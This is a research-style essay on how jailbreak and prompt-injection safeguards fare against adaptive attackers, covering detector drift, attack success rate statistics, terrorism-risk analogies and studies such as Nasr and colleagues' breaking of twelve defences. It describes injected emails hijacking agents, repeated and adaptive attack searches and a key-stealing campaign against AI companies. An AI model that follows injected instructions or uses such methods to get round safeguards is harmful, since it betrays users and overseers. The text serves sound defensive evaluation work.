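Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated as jailbreaks change. They trained a detector on the first month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained a detector every week on its own past judgements, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. They concluded that universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for automatic retraining to keep up.

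This result is encouraging, but the study assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, and it covers only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. The method may also make the drift look slower than it was. Piet and colleagues sampled the JailbreakChat prompts in proportion to their accumulated votes, so a once-popular prompt could stay common in the data after people had stopped using it. Votes also don't show exactly when a prompt stopped working. Attackers who do adapt to a particular defence can defeat it much faster.

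Creo and colleagues argue that talk of an arms race is exaggerated. They compared toxic and normal conversations on a dozen measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was, and found mostly negligible differences. The complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, but the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to a model update. In their view, most users have reached the limit of their ingenuity while developers continue to improve their defences.

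That is reasonable evidence that casual users don't become much more sophisticated, but weaker evidence that their jailbreaks stay the same, because a new trick can be as short and simple as the one it replaces. Casual users also don't need to invent new tricks themselves. Creo and colleagues warn that more advanced attackers could develop methods for ordinary people to copy, and JailbreakChat already worked in much this way.

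Planted injections seem to change slowly. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. They also checked older copies of the pages that contained injections in October 2025, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already had one. This method overstates how long injections last because it leaves out any that disappeared before October. When they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, in some cases because a job advert had expired.

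One likely reason injections change slowly is that most authors never learn whether theirs worked, so they have little reason to revise them. The criminal who stole keys from the AI company's testing system knew immediately that the attack had worked. In a follow-up campaign, the same person found one method that worked and used it, with small adjustments, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

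## Why does an average failure rate mislead when users are hostile?

When people share a working attack, an input that almost never came up in ordinary use can quickly become common and raise the failure rate.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 3 million conversations with a chatbot and finds no harmful replies. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in a million. Suppose also that certain inputs make the chatbot fail half the time, which the developer doesn't know, and that they make up 2 in every billion inputs in ordinary use. If the chatbot never fails on anything else, and each conversation contains one input, the true failure rate is one in a billion. At 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot fails about once every ten days.

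Then someone publishes one of these inputs, and 2,000 people try it once each on the same day. About 1,000 of them get a harmful reply. That day's failure rate is 1,000 in 100 million conversations, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the developer's limit and 10,000 times the earlier rate.

The developer's statistics were correct for ordinary use, where the true rate was a thousand times lower than the limit. The sample had a 0.3% chance of containing a failure. The developer would have had to check 3 billion conversations, a month of traffic, to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

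Even the exact failure rate in ordinary use would not have distinguished this chatbot from one that fails once in a billion times on every input. The second chatbot has the same average rate, but if 2,000 people all sent it the same input, almost certainly none of them would get a harmful response.

### How hostile use changes the weights

For a car, f(x) was always 0 or 1. A language model's replies are partly random, so here f(x) is the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that input x produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. Let P(x) be the share of ordinary inputs that are x, and Q(x) the share of hostile inputs that are x. The failure rates in ordinary and hostile use are

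R_P = Σ P(x) × f(x)

R_Q = Σ Q(x) × f(x)

R_P is the naturalistic failure rate, the one that a sample of ordinary use measures. Multiplying and dividing each term of R_Q by P(x) shows how the two are related:

R_Q = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × f(x)

The hostile rate is therefore an average over ordinary use, with each input's elicitation probability multiplied by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of how common the input is among attackers to how common it is among ordinary users.

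If this ratio never exceeds some number M, then R_Q is at most M × R_P. Such a limit is often reasonable for traffic. If a robotaxi company moves to a city where no situation is more than three times as common as before, its crash rate can at most triple. The limit fails only for situations that the cars have rarely or never encountered, such as snow.

There is no useful M when there are attackers. The 2,000 people in the example send only the published input. If that input accounts for all of the 2 in a billion, the ratio is 500 million, and multiplying that by one in a billion gives a hostile failure rate of one half. If the input is rarer than that, the ratio is even larger. An input that never occurs in ordinary use, such as a string of nonsense characters found by a search program, has a P(x) of zero and adds nothing to R_P even if the model fails on it every time. So R_P can be low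 even when R_Q is as high as the largest value of f(x) an attacker can find.

Real traffic mixes both kinds of use. If a share a of it is hostile, the overall failure rate is

R = (1 − a)R_P + aR_Q

On the day of publication, the hostile share of conversations, a, is 2,000 in 100 million, or 0.00002, and their failure rate, R_Q, is 0.5. Hostile use adds 0.00001 to the overall failure rate and ordinary use adds 0.000000001, so hostile conversations, which are one in 50,000, cause practically all the failures. One person sending the input once every five days would be enough to double the original rate.

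A developer who kept sampling would notice the change, because a new sample of 3 million conversations from that day would contain about 30 failures. The developer could then block the input. Continued sampling is useful if reviewers can recognise harmful replies, but it detects an attack only after people have used it. The failure rate on the day after the repair depends on whether anyone has found another input.

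R_Q also depends on the attacker, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Anthropic's safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 model includes prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan, which built a program to attack AI coding agents in 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on, 0.3% of the program's attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 19.47% of its attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, although this comparison is less reliable because an older model answered many of the requests sent to Opus 5.

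A record of failed attacks has the same limitation, because it covers only the people who tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. He thought training had made such attacks much harder, but that the failures provided "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below 1 in 2,000, but only for similar attempts by similar people.

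### Repeated attempts

Someone who needs only one harmful reply can keep asking. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%, so most people who make a thousand attempts succeed even though the failure rate per attempt is only 0.1%. For the published input in the example, p is one half, so five attempts give a 97% chance. If each of the 2,000 people had been willing to try five times, about 1,940 would have got the harmful reply.

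The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack goals that succeed in a test, therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow. One jailbreak method, which rewrites a refused request and sends it again, originally had five searches of up to five rounds for each harmful goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also tested it with a single search of five rounds, to compare it fairly with a rival method. If each round had an independent 2% chance of success, 25 rounds would succeed for about 40% of goals and five rounds for about 10%. The researchers also sent 50 harmful requests repeatedly in their original wording, to measure how much an attacker gains just by asking again.

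The formula is usually too pessimistic when the attempts are spread over different goals, because some goals are much easier than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a more realistic model in which each harmful request has its own success probability, and attempts are independent only given that probability. If every request has a success probability of 0.1%, a thousand attempts at each will succeed at least once for 63% of requests. But if one request in 500 succeeds half the time and the others never do, the average is still 0.1%, and a thousand attempts at each will succeed for only 0.2% of requests.

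Prompt injection tests show a milder version of the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025, and Anthropic's report has results for two later models. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

| Model | Success rate of one attempt | Number of attempts | Observed success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
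|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 10 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% | 45% |

The Sonnet 5 result comes from the weaker attack program, which succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the program would have succeeded in about 18. This gap grows with the number of attempts, because the attacker succeeds early in the easy scenarios, leaving the remaining attempts for the hard ones.

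An attacker who learns from failures can succeed sooner than the formula predicts. At a constant 0.1% chance per attempt, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success. If the attacker learned enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by another 0.1 percentage points, 37 attempts would be enough.

Developers can also limit an attacker's attempts by banning accounts. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with a constant 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. That is much lower than if the attacker could continue indefinitely, but it assumes the attacker has only one account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%, and some campaigns Anthropic has disrupted used thousands of accounts.

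A single prompt injection can reach many victims. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends the same email, containing a hidden instruction, to a thousand inboxes, each with an AI agent that summarises new messages. If the instruction works, it can compromise every agent that reads it, so the failures happen together.

Some attackers, however, need a technique to work reliably, for example at every stage of a long automated operation. *The Great Pretender* proposes a stricter measure that suits this case, counting a request as successful only if all k attempts succeed. If an input works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success but only a 3% chance of producing five. The chance of at least one success is still the relevant measure for an attacker who wants a single set of instructions.

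### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about the same problem after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when the American government had to divide its security spending among many possible targets. Engineers already had methods for estimating the risk of storms and reactor accidents, but those methods might not work for terrorists, who choose their targets.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to protect a set of sites against chance and against an adversary. A defender facing chance should concentrate spending on the sites where it prevents the most expected damage, while a defender facing an adversary should spread spending to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

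Suppose that an attack or a storm would do 100 units of damage at a port and 60 at an airport. The defender has a budget of 60, and each unit spent at either site prevents one unit of damage there. If a storm will hit one site, with a 30% chance of hitting the port and a 70% chance of hitting the airport, the defender should spend the whole budget on the airport, which leaves an expected damage of 0.3 × 100, or 30. But an attacker would choose the unprotected port and do 100 units of damage. The best plan against an attacker is to spend 50 on the port and 10 on the airport, which limits the damage to 50 units at either site. That plan is worse against the storm because it raises the expected damage from 30 to 50.

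Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, extended the model to several kinds of resource and proved that this pattern is general. With a single resource and fixed probabilities, there is always a best plan in which every site, except at most one, gets full protection or none. Against an adversary, the defender reduces the possible damage to the same level at every site that receives money. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) applies the idea to places with several layers of security, such as schools. It recommends spending more on the outer layers to protect against random risks. Against an adversary, it recommends dividing the money so that no layer is a better target than another.

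A developer who fixes a model's weaknesses in order of how often they occur in ordinary use is planning for chance events, such as storms, rather than for an attacker. In the chatbot example, inputs that make up 2 in a billion of ordinary inputs would be near the bottom of the list, but an attacker who knew of them would use them first.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities for terrorism and argued that expected losses are a useful first indicator of its risk. The usual calculation, which the Department of Homeland Security also used, multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the consequences of success. Every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered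 systems.

Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers act on what they know, which may be more than the analyst knows. Attackers who learn of the analysis can also make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too difficult. The attacker will always choose the middle one, so the attacks ranked highest will never happen. Another attacker might use whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would prove correct.

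The paper's main example applies even if the attacker can't see the analysis. The attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing the deaths at either to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, the ordinary analysis predicts B with certainty, and the defender puts the whole defence on B's target.

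But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and then the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000.

The advantage of 36,000 lives depends heavily on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox accept that the ordinary analysis is right if research can only slightly change the attacker's estimates, because B then remains the better choice whatever the research shows. They also describe an attacker who can find out whether each plan will work and uses A if both will. Their assumptions imply the following expected deaths in the three cases.

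| What the attacker can find out | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, defending only B | Expected deaths, splitting the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the fewest deaths in its worst case. That favours splitting, because its worst case is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. But splitting doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can learn very little. A defender who wants to minimise expected deaths should split only if there is more than a 62.5% chance that the attacker can research B rather than learn very little. If the attacker might be able to research both plans, the threshold is 23%.

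Brown and Cox's numbers don't support their suggestion that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that such an attacker sometimes gives up. The chance of an attack does fall from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, so a successful attack is more likely than when the attacker can learn very little.

They also objected to relying on past data. In a made-up record, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, so a defender would strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If better defences against A pushed everyone towards B, the success rate would roughly double for both groups. A table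 of jailbreaks ranked by past success could mislead a developer in the same way if skilled attackers and beginners preferred different techniques.

The reply shows that an analyst can't treat an attacker's choice like the path of a storm, and that a past success rate reflects who was attacking as well as how good the defences were. Brown and Cox still assign probabilities to an attacker's choices. They reach their figure of 576,000 by giving one choice a 60% probability and the other 40%, and they say explicitly that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. Ezell and colleagues were therefore right that a defender can put a probability on a hostile act, but wrong to say that this is no different from doing so for an engineered system, because an attacker, unlike a reactor, can investigate weak points before acting.

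Brown and Cox also go too far when they dismiss expert judgement. They cite research in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing at political forecasting, but that is only indirect evidence about security analysts. Their own examples are hypothetical and involve a single attacker making one choice. A chatbot faces thousands of attackers making many choices, and so many hostile acts might be regular enough for analysts to estimate their rate, as insurers assume when they price insurance against some kinds of crime.

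Real attackers also differ in how carefully they choose targets. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) modelled a government that doesn't know whether it faces a strategic or a non-strategic attacker. A strategic attacker studies the defences and picks the most damaging target, while a non-strategic attacker chooses according to fixed probabilities. They calculated the expected loss as a weighted average of the two cases, the same form as (1 − a)R_P + aR_Q. Using estimated losses for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million, they compared the expected loss from wrongly assuming that the attacker is strategic with that from wrongly assuming that the attacker is non-strategic.

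Wrongly planning for a strategic attacker generally did less harm than wrongly planning for a non-strategic one, even when the attacker was considerably more likely to be non-strategic. This supports Brown and Cox's advice to hedge, and suggests that a small group of capable attackers can matter more than a large group of careless ones. But Shan and Zhuang assume that strategic attackers can see all the defences and value each target exactly as the government does. They also ignore the possibility that good defences deter attacks. All three assumptions may make strategic attackers more dangerous in the model than in practice.

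### When the average overstates the risk

A failure rate counts harmful replies, not the harm that follows. To estimate harm, each failure needs a weight h(x) for the damage it leads to:

expected harm per input = Σ Q(x) × f(x) × h(x)

A high failure rate can coexist with little harm if h(x) is close to zero for most successful attacks. Of the 1,000 people who got a harmful reply in the example, 990 might have been hobbyists who only took a screenshot. The other 10 might have learned nothing they couldn't have found in a library. Anthropic made this kind of judgement about its Mythos 5.1 model, which gave some specific answers on predatory behaviour in its child safety tests. The company concluded that these answers would not meaningfully help someone who meant harm, because published material on protecting children is equally detailed.

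This argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. A jailbreak that produces an insult or a well-known recipe for a crude weapon changes very little. A jailbreak that solves a problem a capable group was stuck on could do enormous damage even if it worked only once. The developer therefore has to judge the content of the replies and the abilities of the people receiving them, because the failure rate measures neither.

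The average can also overstate risk when attackers are few and inept. Suppose only 20 people tried the published input, and the developer had already retrained the model so that it failed on that input once in 10,000 times. Those 20 people would cause 0.002 failures in total, far fewer than the 0.1 a day from ordinary use before the retraining. Hostile users can even have a lower failure rate than ordinary users. People who copy old jailbreaks may be sending exactly the wording that the developer's classifiers recognise best. R_Q is then below R_P, and their presence reduces the overall rate.

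Laboratory tests can exaggerate how often hostile users succeed, for a similar reason. Gray Swan trained its attack programs on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that each attempt makes them more likely to be detected. The 90.93% success rate against Opus 5 is therefore probably a poor estimate of an ordinary criminal's success rate.

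Relying on attackers being incompetent is still risky. In the chatbot example, only one person needed the skill or patience to find the input, and the other 2,000 copied it.

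## How much do safeguards weaken when attackers adapt?

Testers can measure how much a safeguard weakens by keeping it unchanged and attacking it in two ways. They first send a fixed set of known attacks and record what share succeed. Then an adaptive attacker tries, changing method in response to how the safeguard behaves. If the second success rate is much higher, the first result depended on the attacker not adapting.

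### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences variously add instructions to the model's prompt, retrain the model on examples of attacks, screen text with a separate filter, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to disregard instructions in the material it reads, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

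Their threat model, meaning their assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, has three levels of access. The attacker can inspect the model's internal workings at the highest level, see the probabilities behind each reply at the next, and see only the reply itself at the lowest. The attacker has a lot of computing power at every level. The researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. When they tested filters, they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker would rarely see.

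The original developers had used different models and tests, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack themselves. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads material containing a prompt injection. The adaptive attack was an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
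|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show which defences helped. Under the adaptive search, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, while PromptGuard made no difference. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

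Part of the increase comes from extra attempts, since the search needed only one success in 800 queries. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from that of adaptation in a test at OpenAI. An AI attacker made the same number of queries either independently or in a sequence that let it learn from each result. More queries helped in both cases, but the attacker succeeded more often when it could learn, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

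Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. These defences would have guaranteed that injections failed in most of the study's scenarios, because text the agent reads later can't change the plan. They suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Still, without them the study doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

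The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and people defeated every challenge. In the 29 scenarios where humans could be compared with the automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's attempts but counts only one run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

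### A smaller effect on small models

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven of the same defences on two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

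The two rates on each model come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues used 420 cases for the fixed attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, to save computing time, and they picked cases in which the undefended model had already failed against a fixed attack. This probably exaggerates the effect of adaptation. The results also depend on using only the best attack in each group. When all the attacks count equally, the average for the seven defences on Qwen3-4B rises from about 13% to 24%.

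The PIGuard filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks against Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. But it gave no measurable protection against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 32.1% of the time with no defence and 33.8% with PIGuard. MetaSecAlign remained more effective, with adaptive attacks succeeding 12.5% of the time.

That 12.5% is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for MetaSecAlign, probably in part because the studies were designed differently. Nasr and colleagues matched the attack to the defence and ran their search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's most capable models. He and colleagues used the same six methods on every defence, and in at least one method the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model. Against undefended Qwen3-4B, their adaptive attacks did no better on average than their fixed ones, despite being tested on easier cases, which suggests that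 the attackers were fairly weak.

The models under attack were also less capable. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of its ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B only 48.5%. An agent that often fails at the user's task will probably fail at some of the attacker's too. Finally, the starting rate of 21.7% was much higher than the near-zero rates developers had reported, because He and colleagues took the best of several fixed attacks. This left less room for an increase.

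### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate in most jailbreak studies is the share of goals achieved, such as harmful requests that the model eventually answers, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers also differ on what counts as achieving a goal. The paper argues that two rates are comparable only if both measure the same quantity accurately.

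Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival. For each request, the new method produced 392 replies to choose from and the rival produced one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time, so the two percentages don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to an old Llama model 50 times each in their original wording, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Another study had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although it used a different judge.

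The judge, usually another AI model, decides whether each reply counts as harmful, and its mistakes change the rate. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share u of failures as successes, the expected result is

measured rate = t × α + u × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge has t = 0.9 and u = 0.3 on the first model's replies, the measured rate is 60%. If it has t = 0.76 and u = 0.16 on the second model's replies, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

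The requests in a test set may not be harmful. One set included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of that set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

An attack success rate can also be low because the system does almost nothing. *PIArena* (2026) compared defences on several datasets. On question answering with the Qasper dataset, one adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model, 83% with PIGuard, 4% with DataSentinel and 0% with Attention Tracker. But DataSentinel also cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 0.28 to 0.04, and Attention Tracker cut it to zero. DataFilter did better: 3% of the attacks succeeded, and the score only fell to 0.19.

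The success rate per attempt depends on what attackers are trying to do. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. Participants earned prizes for the shortest successful attack, so anyone who found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

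### Public competitions and stronger automated attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence from human attackers. In a late 2025 competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of this in its final reply to the user.

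Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

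The competition now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. New rounds are needed because a fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers know what is in it. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve them. If a later model scores low on those attacks, it may resist prompt injection in general, or its training may just have covered similar examples.

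He et al. trained Qwen3-4B to resist a set of fixed attacks, plus examples from an automated attacker that mostly repeated two patterns. The model got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on. But the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5% before training.

Training on more varied attacks worked better. He and colleagues rewarded their automated attacker for finding new strategies, and trained the model to check each action against the user's request. The adaptive search then succeeded in only 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). This is encouraging, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 20%.

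OpenAI has applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against a changing population of models that were learning to resist it. On scenarios from the 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people were still more effective than automated attackers. GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company describes as its most robust model to date.

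*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how much the measured success rate depends on the attacker's ability. Attacks carried over from the public competition had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers had teams of AI agents attack Gemini 4 Argon in 100 new scenarios. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, it succeeded in none of the scenarios within 150 queries, which by the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of 320.

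Like any limit based on failed attacks, the 3% limit applied only to attackers similar to those tested. Running more scenarios with the same attackers would not have shown what a stronger attacker could do.

### Is the attacker unrealistically strong?

Few people who attack a chatbot have a research team's skills and computers, so a success rate of 90% in these experiments may greatly exaggerate the practical risk. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that an attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a good result reflects the defence rather than the attacker's limitations. They accept defences such as encryption, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has, but a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented processors does not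 meet that standard.

This is a good reason to distrust a defence that fails the test, but the success rate isn't a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences and used harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so the model had no harmful goal to detect. In a separate test with those defences on and harmful goals, a weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios.

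Attackers with ordinary budgets can also have low success rates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, or 30% when the attacker had four independent tries. The two figures must describe different sets of attempts, because four tries at an average of 5% would succeed at least once in at most 20% of cases. Attacks developed on small open-weight models did not carry over to GPT-5, so an attacker would probably need to develop them on GPT-5 itself or a similarly robust model.

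But when Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. An ordinary customer could send that many in an afternoon, although they wouldn't get the same feedback.

Capable attacking models are also becoming easier to get. Kurakin and colleagues found that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 91% of scenarios within 150 queries. It succeeded in about 3% of scenarios against the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

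## Can accelerated testing or tail forecasting make up the difference?

Ordinary use provides little evidence about rare failures unless the sample is enormous. Vehicle engineers instead simulate dangerous traffic and then correct for how rare it is. Language model researchers measure how close a model comes to failing on a small set of queries, then extrapolate to a much larger number. Both methods can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the tester has to know which inputs the system will receive in use, or at least have a representative sample of them.

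### Making rare crashes common

Some programs that search simulated traffic for crashes look for any crash at all. Others look for the most likely crash, and a few estimate how likely a crash is. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes a survey of such tools by Anthony Corso and colleagues, which found that only two of the nine available tools did more than look for any failure. Finding any failure is a weak test for a car in a city because, as Corso put it, "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash".

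To get a crash rate from staged encounters, testers use importance sampling. They draw test cases from a distribution q in which dangerous situations are common, and multiply each result by the ratio of the situation's natural frequency to its frequency in the test:

θ = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The q(x) terms cancel, leaving the ordinary failure rate. The algebra is the same as for the failure rate in hostile use, but here the tester chooses q and knows P.

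Suppose that 1 in 10,000 encounters with other traffic is an abrupt cut-in, that the car crashes in 10% of these, and never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters. A tester who doesn't know this rate simulates 1,000 encounters and makes half of them abrupt cut-ins. The car crashes about 50 times, a raw rate of 5%. But abrupt cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so the tester counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 1,000 encounters, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million encounters to estimate the crash rate as precisely.

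The method is unbiased only if every situation that could cause a crash in ordinary traffic has some chance of appearing in the test. If that chance is very small, the estimates are still right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that pedestrians also step out from behind vans in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the car hits half of them. The true crash rate is then 6 in 100,000. If the simulator generates this situation only once in 100,000 encounters, a test of 1,000 encounters has a 99.5% chance of containing no such crash, and the estimate will then be about a sixth of the true rate. If one such crash does occur, it counts as ten, and the estimate will be about 170 times the true rate.

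Long drives make the weights harder to control because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for thousands of decisions by other drivers. If a simulator doubled the probability of each of 30 decisions that led to a crash, that crash would have a weight of about one in a billion. Small differences between drives would produce enormous differences in weight, so a few crashes could account for most of the estimate.

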